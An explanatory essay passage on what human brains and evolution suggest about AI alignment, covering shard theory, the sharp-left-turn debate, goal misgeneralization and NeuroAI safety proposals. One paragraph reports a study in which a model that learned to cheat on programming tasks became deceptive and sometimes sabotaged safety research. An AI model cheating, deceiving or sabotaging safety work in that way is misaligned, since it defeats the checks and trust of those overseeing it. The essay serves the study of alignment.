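This warning applies only to AI systems that get their goals mainly from reinforcement learning and keep planning and learning from rewards as they act. Current language models fit this description only partly, because they first learn by imitating human text and reinforcement learning then adjusts the result. Byrnes distinguishes them from the brain-like systems he worries about, but his argument becomes more relevant to them as developers rely more on rewards and less on imitation.

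Quintin Pope and Alex Turner draw a more hopeful lesson from the same source in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). When a child drinks juice and enjoys it, the brain strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to the juice. After this happens many times, the child has learned influences, or "shards", that push the child towards juice when it seems available. Adults end up caring about friends, work and family, and many would refuse a drug they know would be intensely rewarding. Pope and Turner conclude that reward shapes people's values without becoming what they value.

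In a simple form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes an answer, the answer receives a reward R, and training changes each weight by

change = α × R × s

where α sets the step size and s is the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to that weight. A reward of 2 changes the weight twice as much as a reward of 1, and an answer the model never tries is never reinforced. Nothing in the formula requires the model to know about the reward or to want it. Current systems therefore share the property that Pope and Turner need, which is that reward strengthens whatever produced the behaviour.

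MacDiarmid and colleagues tested something close to this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive elsewhere, and sometimes sabotaged safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider bad behaviour mostly disappeared. The same rewards had different effects depending on whether cheating was presented as acceptable. This supports Pope and Turner's account of how reward works, but it also shows that the resulting values can be bad.

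The hopeful conclusion also requires AI systems to have the innate social drives that children share, which current systems lack. Byrnes thinks these drives explain much of why most people become decent. Some people who grow up in ordinary, caring families still show little remorse, so upbringing alone does not seem to be enough. Language models do learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who have these drives. How well that substitutes for having them is an open question that evidence about humans cannot settle.

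### What evolution does and does not predict

Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet people use contraception and few care how many copies of their genes exist. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses this example to show how training for one objective can produce a system that pursues another. Nate Soares made a stronger claim in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects an AI system's abilities to extend to many new areas quite suddenly, while whatever kept its goals aligned stops working, as happened when humans moved from the savannah to the modern world.

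Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution changes only the genome, which sets up a brain's learning rules and rewards. The brain then learns far more in a lifetime than evolution could ever select for, but most of that knowledge used to be lost at death. Once people could pass on what they had learned, their abilities grew very quickly. Developers adjust a network's weights directly and keep the results, so AI training does not have this bottleneck. Pope also argues that a person raised today is more like a new training run than a finished product of the savannah in an unfamiliar setting, because each modern brain has learned from modern experience.

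The strong analogy therefore holds only if an outer process sets up a much more powerful inner learner and cannot correct what that learner picks up. Current training mostly doesn't meet these conditions, because developers can test a model during training and change its weights again. But the difference could shrink. Mowshowitz argued in a 2023 response to Pope that AI development could still produce its own sudden jumps. In his 2025 review of the debate, Byrnes sees the danger in systems that keep learning by themselves, without people supplying the data. If an agent spent months teaching itself, the process would be closer to human learning over a lifetime than to today's pretraining.

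Hubinger's weaker claim survives Pope's criticism, and it no longer depends on evolution. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still avoid obstacles, but it had learned a different goal from the one the researchers intended. This experiment is better evidence about networks than the human case because it used a trained network and other researchers can repeat it. Neither example shows how often such failures will occur in larger systems.

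### Can neuroscience make AI safer?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli, Adam Marblestone, Anthony Zador and others, proposes studying the brain to find ways to make AI safer. Its suggestions include copying the features that make human vision hard to fool, training AI on brain recordings, inferring the brain's reward and loss functions, simulating whole brains and bodies, and using neuroscience methods to inspect artificial neural networks.

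The proposal on vision has some experimental support. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Zhe Li and colleagues (2019) recorded activity in the visual cortex of mice. They then trained an image network with an added penalty when the similarities between its responses to different images didn't match those in the mice's neural responses. The network became more resistant to random noise and to adversarial images. But this result concerns errors in perception, and a system that perceives accurately can still pursue a harmful goal.

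Inferring the brain's reward functions, which is close to what Byrnes recommends, would address goals more directly but would be much harder. Researchers would need to identify the innate circuits behind compassion, describe them precisely enough to program, and check that they have the same effect in a machine with a different body and different early experiences. People are also an imperfect standard, since their brains produce cruelty and deceit as well as compassion. And a good account of how the brain learns could help developers build more capable systems before anyone knew how to make them safe.

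If human-level AI arrives around 2030, safety proposals that require a simulation of the human brain will probably come too late, since the Human Brain Project did not produce one in ten years. Tuning models on existing brain recordings and improving tools for inspecting networks could help sooner.
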